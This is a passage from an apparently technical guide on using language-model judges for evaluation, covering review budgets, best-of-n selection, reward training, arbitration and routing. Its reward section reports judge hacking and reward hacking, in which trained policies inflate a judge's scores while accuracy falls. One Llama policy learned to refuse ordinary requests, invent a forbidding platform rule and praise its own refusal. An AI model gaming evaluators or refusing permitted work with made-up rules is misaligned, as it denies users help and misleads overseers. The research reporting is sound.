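A filter that checks a reply while the user is reading it doesn't have time to write a long rationale after every sentence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares a 2-billion-parameter model, trained to return a probability of harm in one pass, with a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the same data. The single-pass model was about 150 times faster. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are right, was slightly higher on harmful replies (77.3 against 76.6) and lower on harmful requests (75.9 against 78.7). Its probability comes from a purpose-built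 classifier, so the result supports single-pass screening in general more than it supports reading verdict tokens.

### Choosing which answers a person should check

A reviewer who can check one answer in twenty needs as many errors as possible among the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. How the judge orders the other 95% makes no difference. AUROC is a poor guide here, and Gulati and Wunder prove why. Let R(m) be the share of all errors that a review of the lowest-scoring fraction m would catch, and let π₀ be the share of answers that are wrong. Then

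average of R(m) over all budgets m from 0 to 1 = π₀/2 + (1 − π₀) × AUROC.

To see why, we can add answers to the review pile one at a time, lowest score first, and record what share of all errors the pile contains after each addition. Across the additions that are errors, this share rises evenly from 0 to 1 and averages one half. When we add a correct answer, the share is the fraction of errors that scored below it, and the average of this fraction over all correct answers is the AUROC. AUROC therefore gives a review of 80% of the answers as much weight as a review of 5%.

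Gulati and Wunder had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solve problems from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and then judge their own answers. They compared p(YES), read before any reasoning, with a probe on the judge's activations at the same position. They trained the probe on thousands of labelled answers. It was a small neural network, whereas Radharapu and colleagues used linear probes.

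| Judge and dataset | Errors caught by p(YES) at 5% review | Errors caught by the probe | Most that any score could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 30.8% | 40.2% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 12.0% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 15.7% | 17.0% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10% |

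The probe caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors. The last column, 5% divided by the error rate, is the largest share of errors that a 5% review could catch, which helps explain the small gains. Llama got nearly half of the MATH problems wrong, so a 5% review could catch only about 10% of its errors, and the probe reached that limit. Almost every answer the probe sent for review was wrong, compared with about four in five for p(YES).

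For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, comparing AUROCs would hide the probe's advantage at a 5% review budget. The probe's AUROC was 0.858 and the snap score's was 0.873, a difference within sampling error. By the formula above, the probe catches 83% of errors and the snap score 84%, averaged over all budgets. At 5% review, however, the probe catches 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

A better ranking also means fewer wrong answers among those that nobody checks. If b is the fraction reviewed, that error rate is

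π₀ × (1 − R) / (1 − b).

For Llama on GSM8K, where 17.8% of the answers were wrong, it is 16.5% with the snap score and 14.5% with the probe. As more GSM8K answers were reviewed, the probe's advantage grew for Llama but shrank towards zero for Gemma and Qwen2.5, and at 20% review it was no longer clear for either.

The probe also transfers poorly between datasets. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than that of a probe trained on the test dataset. The untrained snap score beat the transferred probe in five of six cases. The models' numerical precision and the length limit on answers also differed between the datasets, so the change of dataset may not be the only cause. p(YES) is the safer choice for anyone without labels from the new setting.

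These results don't test whether reasoning would find more of the errors, because neither score came after a rationale. The comparison also favors the probe, since p(YES) used no labels.

Finding errors is a different task from finding the errors that more computation would fix. Gulati and Wunder also used the scores to choose 10% of GSM8K problems for five new attempts and a majority vote. For Llama, choosing with the probe raised accuracy by 1.22 points more than choosing with the snap score. For Gemma, there was no difference. Five new attempts on every problem would have corrected 120 of Llama's wrong answers but made 28 of its correct answers wrong. Similarly, an evaluator who sends only low-scoring cases to a reasoning judge risks replacing some correct verdicts with wrong ones.

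### Picking the best of several responses

Developers often generate several responses to one prompt and keep the one that the judge scores highest. The judge then has to rank responses to the same prompt, which is harder than telling good answers from bad ones across different prompts. Landesberg tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100, and Landesberg measured how much of the possible gain its choices achieved:

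recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random choice)

Across all responses, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider acceptable. But recovery was only 21.0%, and the judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts drew poor responses from every model, and the judge and the reference both scored those responses low. That agreement raises the overall correlation but doesn't help anyone choose among four responses to one prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.27.

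Ties made the choice of response worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. In one illustration, four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

These were written scores, so the test doesn't compare a snap score with a reasoned verdict. But the weighted mean solves the problem of ties. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge scored a correct and an incorrect attempt at a task 100 times. The probability-weighted mean put the correct attempt ahead 69 times on a five-point scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale, with no ties on either. It ranked the incorrect attempt higher in the other runs, so using it turns some ties into errors.

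Another remedy is to have the judge compare responses directly. On 7,000 pairs of responses, asking GPT-5 which was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, though the set included 500 very easy pairs, which inflate the recovery figures. In a stricter test with four responses, where Landesberg compared every pair and accounted for the tokens used, direct comparison did worse than separate scores for GPT-4.1-mini and, in a small pilot, for GPT-5.

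A judge's accuracy on pairs doesn't reliably predict its accuracy when choosing among more responses. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate at picking the right response when it appeared with four to seven flawed alternatives instead of one. If a judge has a 90% chance of ranking the right response above each of four alternatives, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 66% chance of ranking that response above all four.

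A stronger judge improves recovery more than recalibration does. On 500 of the prompts, recovery was 69.4% with GPT-5.2 and 18.6% with Llama-3.3-70B. Recalibration that preserved the order of the scores improved overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged. Landesberg considers overall correlation a reasonable measure for comparing whole models over many prompts.

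### Rewarding a model in training

Reward is the most demanding use of the score, because the model being trained, called the policy, changes its outputs to raise it. The policy will tend to learn outputs that exploit any weakness in the judge.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used a snap score directly as the reward. The judge read each solution to a GSM8K problem without the reference answer, and the policy's reward was a calibrated version of the gap between the judge's logits for Yes and No. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings of policy and judge where Wang logged it. Accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings, and it collapsed with weak judges. In the worst case, the judge's acceptance rate for a small policy's answers rose from 62% to 100%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

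When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one still showed no clear gain, so the judge may not have caused its failure to improve. Judges with a higher AUROC before training were generally fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 pairings. A strong judge still accepted one solution that was correct up to its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

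Wang did not test reasoning judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without reasoning in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions whose answers no program can check. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the true standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, some with reasoning and some without, to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. The reward was the weighted mean of the smaller judge's score.

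Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge of up to 14 billion parameters ended up exploiting that judge. Most reached the maximum reward of 9 while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. For policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, steeply so after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps.

When the researchers then read the outputs, they found that a Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a platform rule that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. When asked for 350 words on habits for success, it replied that it could not write text of any kind. It used this strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, where the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing,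 above Gemini 2.5. Warnings in the prompt for gpt-oss-120b did not stop the strategy.

Ordinary tests of the judges did little to predict how policies trained against them would behave. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, yet their policies turned out very differently. Adding rubrics raised the non-reasoning judge's score to 89.7, but its policies still exploited it.

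Reasoning alone wasn't enough either. Judges that learned to reason without copying gpt-oss-120b's rationales were exploited in the same way as the non-reasoning ones. The same happened to judges that wrote only about 43 tokens of reasoning, whereas the successful ones wrote about 980. Part of the apparent success may therefore come from training the small judge to miss the same errors as the large one. A reasoned score is the better reward on this evidence, but a developer can't confirm that training worked by having another judge score the outputs. Someone has to read them or check them against known answers.

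### Matching the signal to the job

The evidence is strongest for strict limits on false alarms, where the researchers compared the two signals directly. It is less direct for reviews and for picking the best response.

| Use | What the score must do | Signal the evidence favors |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per case | Be right as often as possible | Reasoned verdict where the judge must work something out |
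| Flagging with very few false alarms | Keep wrong flags away from the top of the scale | Snap score, or its average with the post-reasoning probability |
| Screening a reply as it appears | Give an answer within a fraction of a second | A single pass without reasoning |
| Choosing a few answers for review | Put errors at the very bottom | Probe trained on labels from the same setting, otherwise the snap score |
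| Picking the best of several responses | Separate similar responses to one prompt | Weighted mean or direct comparison, tested on sets of the same size |
| Training reward | Resist a model that is trying to raise it | Score after long reasoning, with checks that don't rely on a judge |

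## Deciding which signal to follow, with a worked example

Published results can suggest which signal to start with, but an evaluator's own judge, prompt and cases will differ from those in any study. For the most common job, recording one verdict per case, evaluators can choose a signal by labelling cases from their own data where the two signals disagree. They don't need to label cases where the signals agree, because the verdict would be the same either way.

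### Collecting and labelling the conflicts

The evaluator collects both a snap score and a reasoned verdict from the judge on a random sample of real cases. The evaluator should log the snap score for each response order, every rationale with its verdict, the exact prompt, the model version and the hosting service. The snap score has to be logged at the time because it can't be reconstructed later from the probability that follows the rationale. The checks on compliance, response order and parsing then remove the false conflicts.

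A conflict that depends on a single rationale may disappear on a rerun, so the evaluator samples several rationales and takes the majority verdict. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) offers a rough guide to how many to sample. Averaging a judge's scores over several samples raised its accuracy from 71.7% with one sample to 78.4% with three, 80.1% with five and 81.5% with eight. Five samples gave 86% of the gain from eight. A smaller judge reached 79.2% with eight samples, slightly better than the larger one with three.

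A person then labels a random sample of the remaining conflicts. The labeller sees the two responses in random order, without the judge's verdicts or rationales, because reading a persuasive case for one response would bias their judgment. Including some cases where the two signals agree keeps the labeller from assuming that every pair is a close call, and lets the evaluator estimate overall accuracy.

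### An invented example

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of responses, and the evaluator has labels for all of them. These numbers are invented:

| | Reasoned verdict right | Reasoned verdict wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap verdict right | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Snap verdict wrong | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The snap score and the reasoned verdict disagree on 160 pairs. The reasoned verdict is right on 100 of them, so reasoning's win share is 62.5%. Both signals are right on another 720 pairs, so someone who always picked the right signal would score 720 + 160 = 880. No rule for choosing between the signals can beat that, because both are wrong on the remaining 120 pairs.

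McNemar's test checks whether a split of 100 to 60 could easily arise by chance. If the two signals were equally accurate, each conflict would be like a coin toss. With b conflicts won by reasoning and c won by the snap score, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (100 − 60)² / 160 = 10.

If the two signals were equally accurate, the value would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 10 or more about 0.2% of the time, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that this judge's reasoned verdict is better on average. The 840 agreements don't appear in the formula, so labeling only the 160 conflicts would have been enough for the test. With only a couple of dozen conflicts, an exact binomial calculation is safer than this approximation.

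The test treats the pairs as independent, which exaggerates the certainty when they aren't, as is often the case. Villuri and colleagues used an exact version to compare forced reads with written verdicts. In 420 pairs, swapping the order of the responses flipped the result of one method but not the other. The forced read flipped in 405 of these pairs and the written verdict in 15. The test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁹, but the pairs weren't independent, so the researchers relied instead on an interval computed by resampling whole experimental conditions. An evaluator whose data has several pairs for each prompt should similarly resample whole prompts.

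### Looking for a better rule

Always following the reasoned verdict is now the rule to beat. The evaluator can look for conflicts where the snap score does better, starting with those where it strongly favors its verdict:

| Snap score for the verdict it favors | Conflicts | Reasoning right | Win share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 64% to 80% |
| 0.80 or above | 50 | 20 | 40% | 28% to 54% |

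The judge from the opening example gave A a snap score of 0.70 and then argued for B. If it were the judge in this worked example, the evaluator should record B and expect to be right about 73% of the time.

Following the snap score only when it is at least 0.80 would give 720 + 80 + 30 = 830 right verdicts, ten more than always following the reasoning. But the interval for the snap score's win share on the 50 pairs with strong snap scores includes one half, so either signal could be more accurate on such pairs. The difference between the two rules is also not significant under McNemar's test. They differ only on those 50 pairs, which split 30 to 20 and give a statistic of 2.

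More labels could settle this. If the true win share is 40%, the evaluator needs about 195 conflicts with strong snap scores for an 80% chance of ruling out an even split. This judge produces 50 of them per 1,000 pairs, so the evaluator would have to run about 4,000 pairs through both modes, but a person would label only those conflicts. Until then, the reasoned verdict is the better-supported choice for accuracy.

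The evaluator should also compare win shares by type of task, since reasoning helps much more with some tasks than with others. But the groups soon become too small. Four types of task and two levels of snap score would divide the 160 conflicts into groups of about 20, and if reasoning won 12 of 20, the interval would run from 39% to 78%. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes a similar problem in combining several judges. With few labels, simple methods often captured most of the useful information, and a table with a separate entry for every combination of verdicts helped only when each entry had enough cases.

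The evaluator should therefore start with one or two splits that they had reason to expect would matter, such as mathematics versus matters of taste. They should also check whether one split largely overlaps with another. If most of the 50 strong snap scores came from safety comparisons, the low win share might be due mostly to the task rather than to the strength of the score.

An evaluator who tries cutoffs of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 and keeps the best will overestimate its benefit if they measure it on the same conflicts. They can avoid this by choosing the cutoff on one part of the labelled conflicts and testing it on the rest. If it doesn't do better there than always following the reasoned verdict, they keep that simpler rule.

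### After a change of model, prompt or cases

Updating a judge can change one signal and leave the other intact. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced three open judges with their successors and had the old and new versions score the same machine learning research proposals. One of the successors, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, unlike its predecessor, 3.1. Its rationales were still specific to each proposal, and when it listed defects without scoring, the lists still distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones.

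Across the three replacements, 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Rerunning the same version also changed some of them, but switching to the new version increased the turnover by 12 to 35 percentage points.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of cases before deploying it. If more than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed proposals get nearly the same scores, the developer should not deploy the judge. If the new judge ranks the cases differently from the old one by more than a rerun would explain, the developer should rescore old cases or keep the old judge. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, recalibration is enough. The researchers set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they are reasonable starting points rather than established limits.

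The old labels remain useful for deciding which signal to follow because they describe the pairs of responses, not the judge. But after a change of model or prompt, the judge will contradict its snap score on different pairs, and someone has to label those before the evaluator can estimate the new win share.

An unchanged judge can also become less reliable as the cases change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. One remedy is to keep labelling a small sample. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people rated about 300 explanations a week, sampled according to whether the system had served, revised or dropped them. The developers checked whether the judge's agreement with people fell within the range among at least three human raters. It did so every week during a large online test, so they never had to retune the judge. An evaluator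 could add recent conflicts to a weekly sample like this.

### Combining both signals in one score

A cutoff of 0.80 treats a snap score of 0.81 the same as one of 0.99. Logistic regression can use the whole score:

log-odds that B is better = β₀ + β₁S + β₂R

Here S is the log-odds of the snap score for B, and R is +1 if the reasoned verdict is B and −1 if it is A. Software fits the three weights to the labelled cases. The snap score overrules the reasoning only when its term outweighs the others. If the evaluator samples several rationales, R can instead reflect how many favored B.

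Adding the two signals' log-odds, instead of fitting the regression, works if their errors are independent, but in the invented example they are not. The snap verdict's accuracy of 78% corresponds to log-odds of 1.27, and the reasoned verdict's 82% to 1.52. When the two agree, the sum is 2.78, which implies that the shared verdict is right 94% of the time. It is actually right on 720 of 840 pairs, or 86%. Both verdicts are wrong on the other 120 pairs, compared with about 40 if their errors were independent. If the judge misreads the question in the same way both times, adding the log-odds counts one mistake as two separate pieces of evidence.

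A regression on the labels corrects for this. If it uses only the two verdicts, not the strength of the snap score, the fitted weights are 0.64 for the snap verdict and 1.15 for the reasoned one. The snap verdict's weight is about half what simple addition would give it. The regression has to include some labelled agreements, because the conflicts alone don't show how often both signals are wrong.

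Shared errors are a problem even between different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one statement relates to another, using questions that 100 people had each answered. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is approximately

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Methods that weighted the judges differently closed at most 11% of the gap between this and what independent judges would have achieved. In the invented example, the correlation is about 0.51, which makes the two signals worth only 1.3 independent ones.

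A combined score can rank cases better without improving the final decisions. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu combined confidence with a check for mixed evidence to find one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a score ranks the riskiest cases first, rose from 0.464 with confidence alone to 0.589 with the combination. Xu then used the two signals to decide which verdicts to accept. When the system accepted 28.8% of the claims, the error rate was higher with the combination than with confidence alone (22.0% against 20.7%), but when it accepted 25.6%, the combination's error rate was 4.1 points lower. An evaluator should test the final rule on held-out conflicts, even if the combined score ranks cases well.

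### Sending conflicts to a person or a stronger judge

If a person settled all 160 conflicts in the invented example correctly, the total number of correct verdicts would reach 880. If the budget covers only some of them, the 50 pairs with strong snap scores should be checked first. Checking those 50 would correct 30 reasoned verdicts, or three in five. Checking the other 110 would correct another 30, or about one in four.

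A stronger judge is cheaper than a person, but its accuracy has to be tested on the conflicts themselves. If it were right on 80% of them, the total would be 848. If it were right on only 62.5%, it would do no better than the original judge's reasoning. Its average accuracy on a public benchmark is a poor guide to its accuracy here, because conflicts are often difficult and different models often make the same mistakes. Sending conflicts elsewhere also wouldn't catch any of the 120 shared errors.

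Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, decide by confidence which of all the cases to pass on, and their method comes with a guarantee. The judge's verdict stands if its confidence is at least λ. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The user chooses an acceptable disagreement rate α and a failure probability δ. The method then finds a cutoff that satisfies

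P(verdict agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. To find it, the software starts at a very strict cutoff, such as 0.999, and gradually lowers it. At each step it counts the errors among the labelled cases above the cutoff and computes an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. It stops before this limit exceeds α. Suppose α and δ are both 0.10 and 100 labelled cases are above the cutoff. Five errors pass the test, but six fail, because a judge with a true error rate of 10% would make six or fewer about 12% of the time.

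Jung and colleagues tested this on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using 500 labels for calibration and moving from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. With a target of 85% agreement, the system gave verdicts on 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 alone, with a cutoff chosen to meet the target on the labelled cases but without the safety margin, gave verdicts on 60.9% of cases and met the target in only 54.4% of trials.

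The cost depends on the target and on how the system measures confidence. For a target of 80%, a version with one model call per judge covered 77.6% of the cases at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 for everything. For the 85% target, another version showed each judge sample preferences from five simulated annotators and averaged its probabilities. This improved the confidence estimates but cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 call on every case.

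*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a newer method that accepts more verdicts but gives a weaker guarantee. It measures confidence by the snap score averaged over both orders. With α = 0.10, each right verdict above the cutoff subtracts 0.1 from a running total and each wrong one adds 0.9. A cutoff is acceptable if the total is −1 or lower, so 100 accepted cases may include at most nine errors. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, whereas Jung and colleagues limit the chance that any particular calibration fails. In the paper's tests, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so some individual calibrations probably exceeded 10%.

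Both methods assume that the labelled cases and the new ones come from the same source. As with calibration, a guarantee over all cases doesn't carry over to the conflicts. Suppose the invented judge gives a snap score of at least 0.80 on 550 pairs. Its snap verdict is right on 495 of them, or 90%, but on the 50 conflicts among them it is right only 60% of the time. The evaluator has to calibrate on conflicts alone to get a guarantee for them. With a target of 90%, this judge would probably have to pass nearly all conflicts on.

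### Choosing before the judge reasons

Arbitration happens after both signals exist, so the evaluator has already run the reasoning on every case. Routing decides beforehand which cases to reason about. This can save a lot of computation, but the router has to predict where reasoning will help without knowing whether the two verdicts will conflict.

The rule with a cutoff of 0.80 can also serve as a router. It always follows snap scores of 0.80 or above, so the judge doesn't need to reason about those 550 pairs. Suppose reasoning takes five times as much compute as a snap score. Reasoning about all 1,000 pairs then takes 5,000 units, and arbitration takes 6,000. Getting a snap score for every pair but reasoning about only the other 450 takes 3,250. The interval that made the rule unconvincing as a way to raise accuracy matters less here. Even if reasoning is right in 54% of the conflicts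 with strong snap scores, skipping it loses only about four correct verdicts per 1,000 pairs. An evaluator could reasonably accept that loss to use 35% less compute than reasoning about every pair.

Zhang and colleagues trained a router called RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), which chooses a mode from the text of the question and responses. It works as follows:

1. Run the judge with and without reasoning on labelled pairs, and record whether each verdict is right and how many tokens it takes. The main experiments used 40,000 training pairs.
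2. Convert the question and both responses into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A small neural network turns these into a probability of choosing the reasoning mode.
3. For a batch of pairs, choose modes according to the network's probabilities and look up the resulting correctness r (1 or 0) and cost c.
4. Reweight the batch to imitate less favorable data. When measuring accuracy, give each pair a weight proportional to exp[(r̄ − r) / τ], so that errors count more. When measuring cost, use exp[(c − c̄) / τ], so that expensive pairs count more. Here r̄ and c̄ are the batch averages, and a smaller τ makes the reweighting stronger.
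5. Adjust the network to increase the weighted accuracy minus λ times the weighted cost. A small bonus for randomness keeps it from settling on one mode too early.
6. Raise the price λ if the weighted cost exceeds the budget, and otherwise lower it, but never below zero.
7. Repeat, then keep the version with the best accuracy on validation data among those within the budget.

The weight λ sets how much improvement justifies reasoning. If λ is 0.05 and reasoning uses 5 units of compute instead of 1, the router should choose reasoning only when it raises the chance of a right verdict by more than 0.05 × 4 = 20 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the reweighting and the randomness bonus.

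One test used Llama-3.1-8B as the non-reasoning judge and a related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output as the reasoning judge. The random router sent the same share of pairs to the reasoning judge as RACER did, but chose them at random.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.00 |
| RACER, budget of 2 | 79.4% | 2.05 |
| Random router, same share | 73.0% | 2.44 |
| RACER, budget of 3 | 80.9% | 2.89 |
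| Random router, same share | 76.1% | 3.15 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.12 |

With a budget of 3, RACER was one percentage point more accurate than constant reasoning and used 30% less compute. It can be more accurate because it sometimes skips reasoning that would have changed a right verdict to a wrong one. It also used less compute than the random router, which reasoned equally often, so it must have picked pairs that needed shorter rationales.

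On Qwen3 judges with a budget of 4, RACER beat the best of three earlier routers by 0.6 to 1.1 points. But the budget was tight for the smallest judge, whose reasoning used 19 times the resources of its short replies. With that judge, RACER reached 72.2%, compared with 78.4% for reasoning every time, although the two figures may be averaged differently across benchmarks.

The reweighting helps when new cases differ from the training data. In one test, reasoning cost 3.4 times as much as a short reply on the training data and 4.7 times as much on the new data. Reweighting the costs kept the router within its budget but reduced its accuracy somewhat. The main benchmark tests reweighted only correctness, so they provide little evidence of how well this budget protection works in general.

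RACER suits someone who will judge many cases and already has thousands of labelled pairs, though its developers did not test it with a true snap score as the low-compute mode. For a smaller project, a cutoff on the snap score is easier to build and test.

### When labels or token probabilities are missing

Without labels, an evaluator can't estimate the win share, and asking more models is a poor substitute. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed on the main dataset, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to base the default on research on similar tasks. Where the judge must work something out, the majority verdict over several rationales is the defensible choice. A snap verdict is defensible when a small judge compares a mathematics answer with a supplied key, and a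 snap score is defensible when false alarms must be very rare. For matters of taste, the evidence is mixed, so the evaluator can record conflicts as ties.

Sometimes the choice of signal doesn't affect which model comes out ahead. Suppose the 1,000 pairs compare model M with model N, and M wins 520 of the 840 pairs on which the two signals agree. N wins the other 320, so it would have only 480 wins even if it won all 160 conflicts. The evaluator can report that M is ahead on this judge's verdicts without resolving the conflicts.

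If there are labels but no token probabilities, the evaluator can ask the judge for an immediate one-letter verdict and compare it with the reasoned one. McNemar's test still works because it needs only verdicts. The evaluator can roughly estimate the strength of the snap score by repeating the immediate question or asking the judge to state a probability. The majority reasoned verdict remains the sensible default until the labels support a better rule.

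With labels, the evaluator can also flag doubtful verdicts from the rationale alone. On three of the company rubrics described earlier, the VERDI method of Qi and colleagues flagged 17% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts for human review and caught 71% to 88% of the errors. The researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best separation, so the method would probably perform somewhat worse on new cases.

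An evaluator with neither labels nor token probabilities can sample several rationales in each order, take the majority verdict for each, and record a tie if the two orders disagree. But labelling even 30 conflicts between immediate and reasoned verdicts is worthwhile. If the reasoned verdict is right in at least 21 of them, chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.
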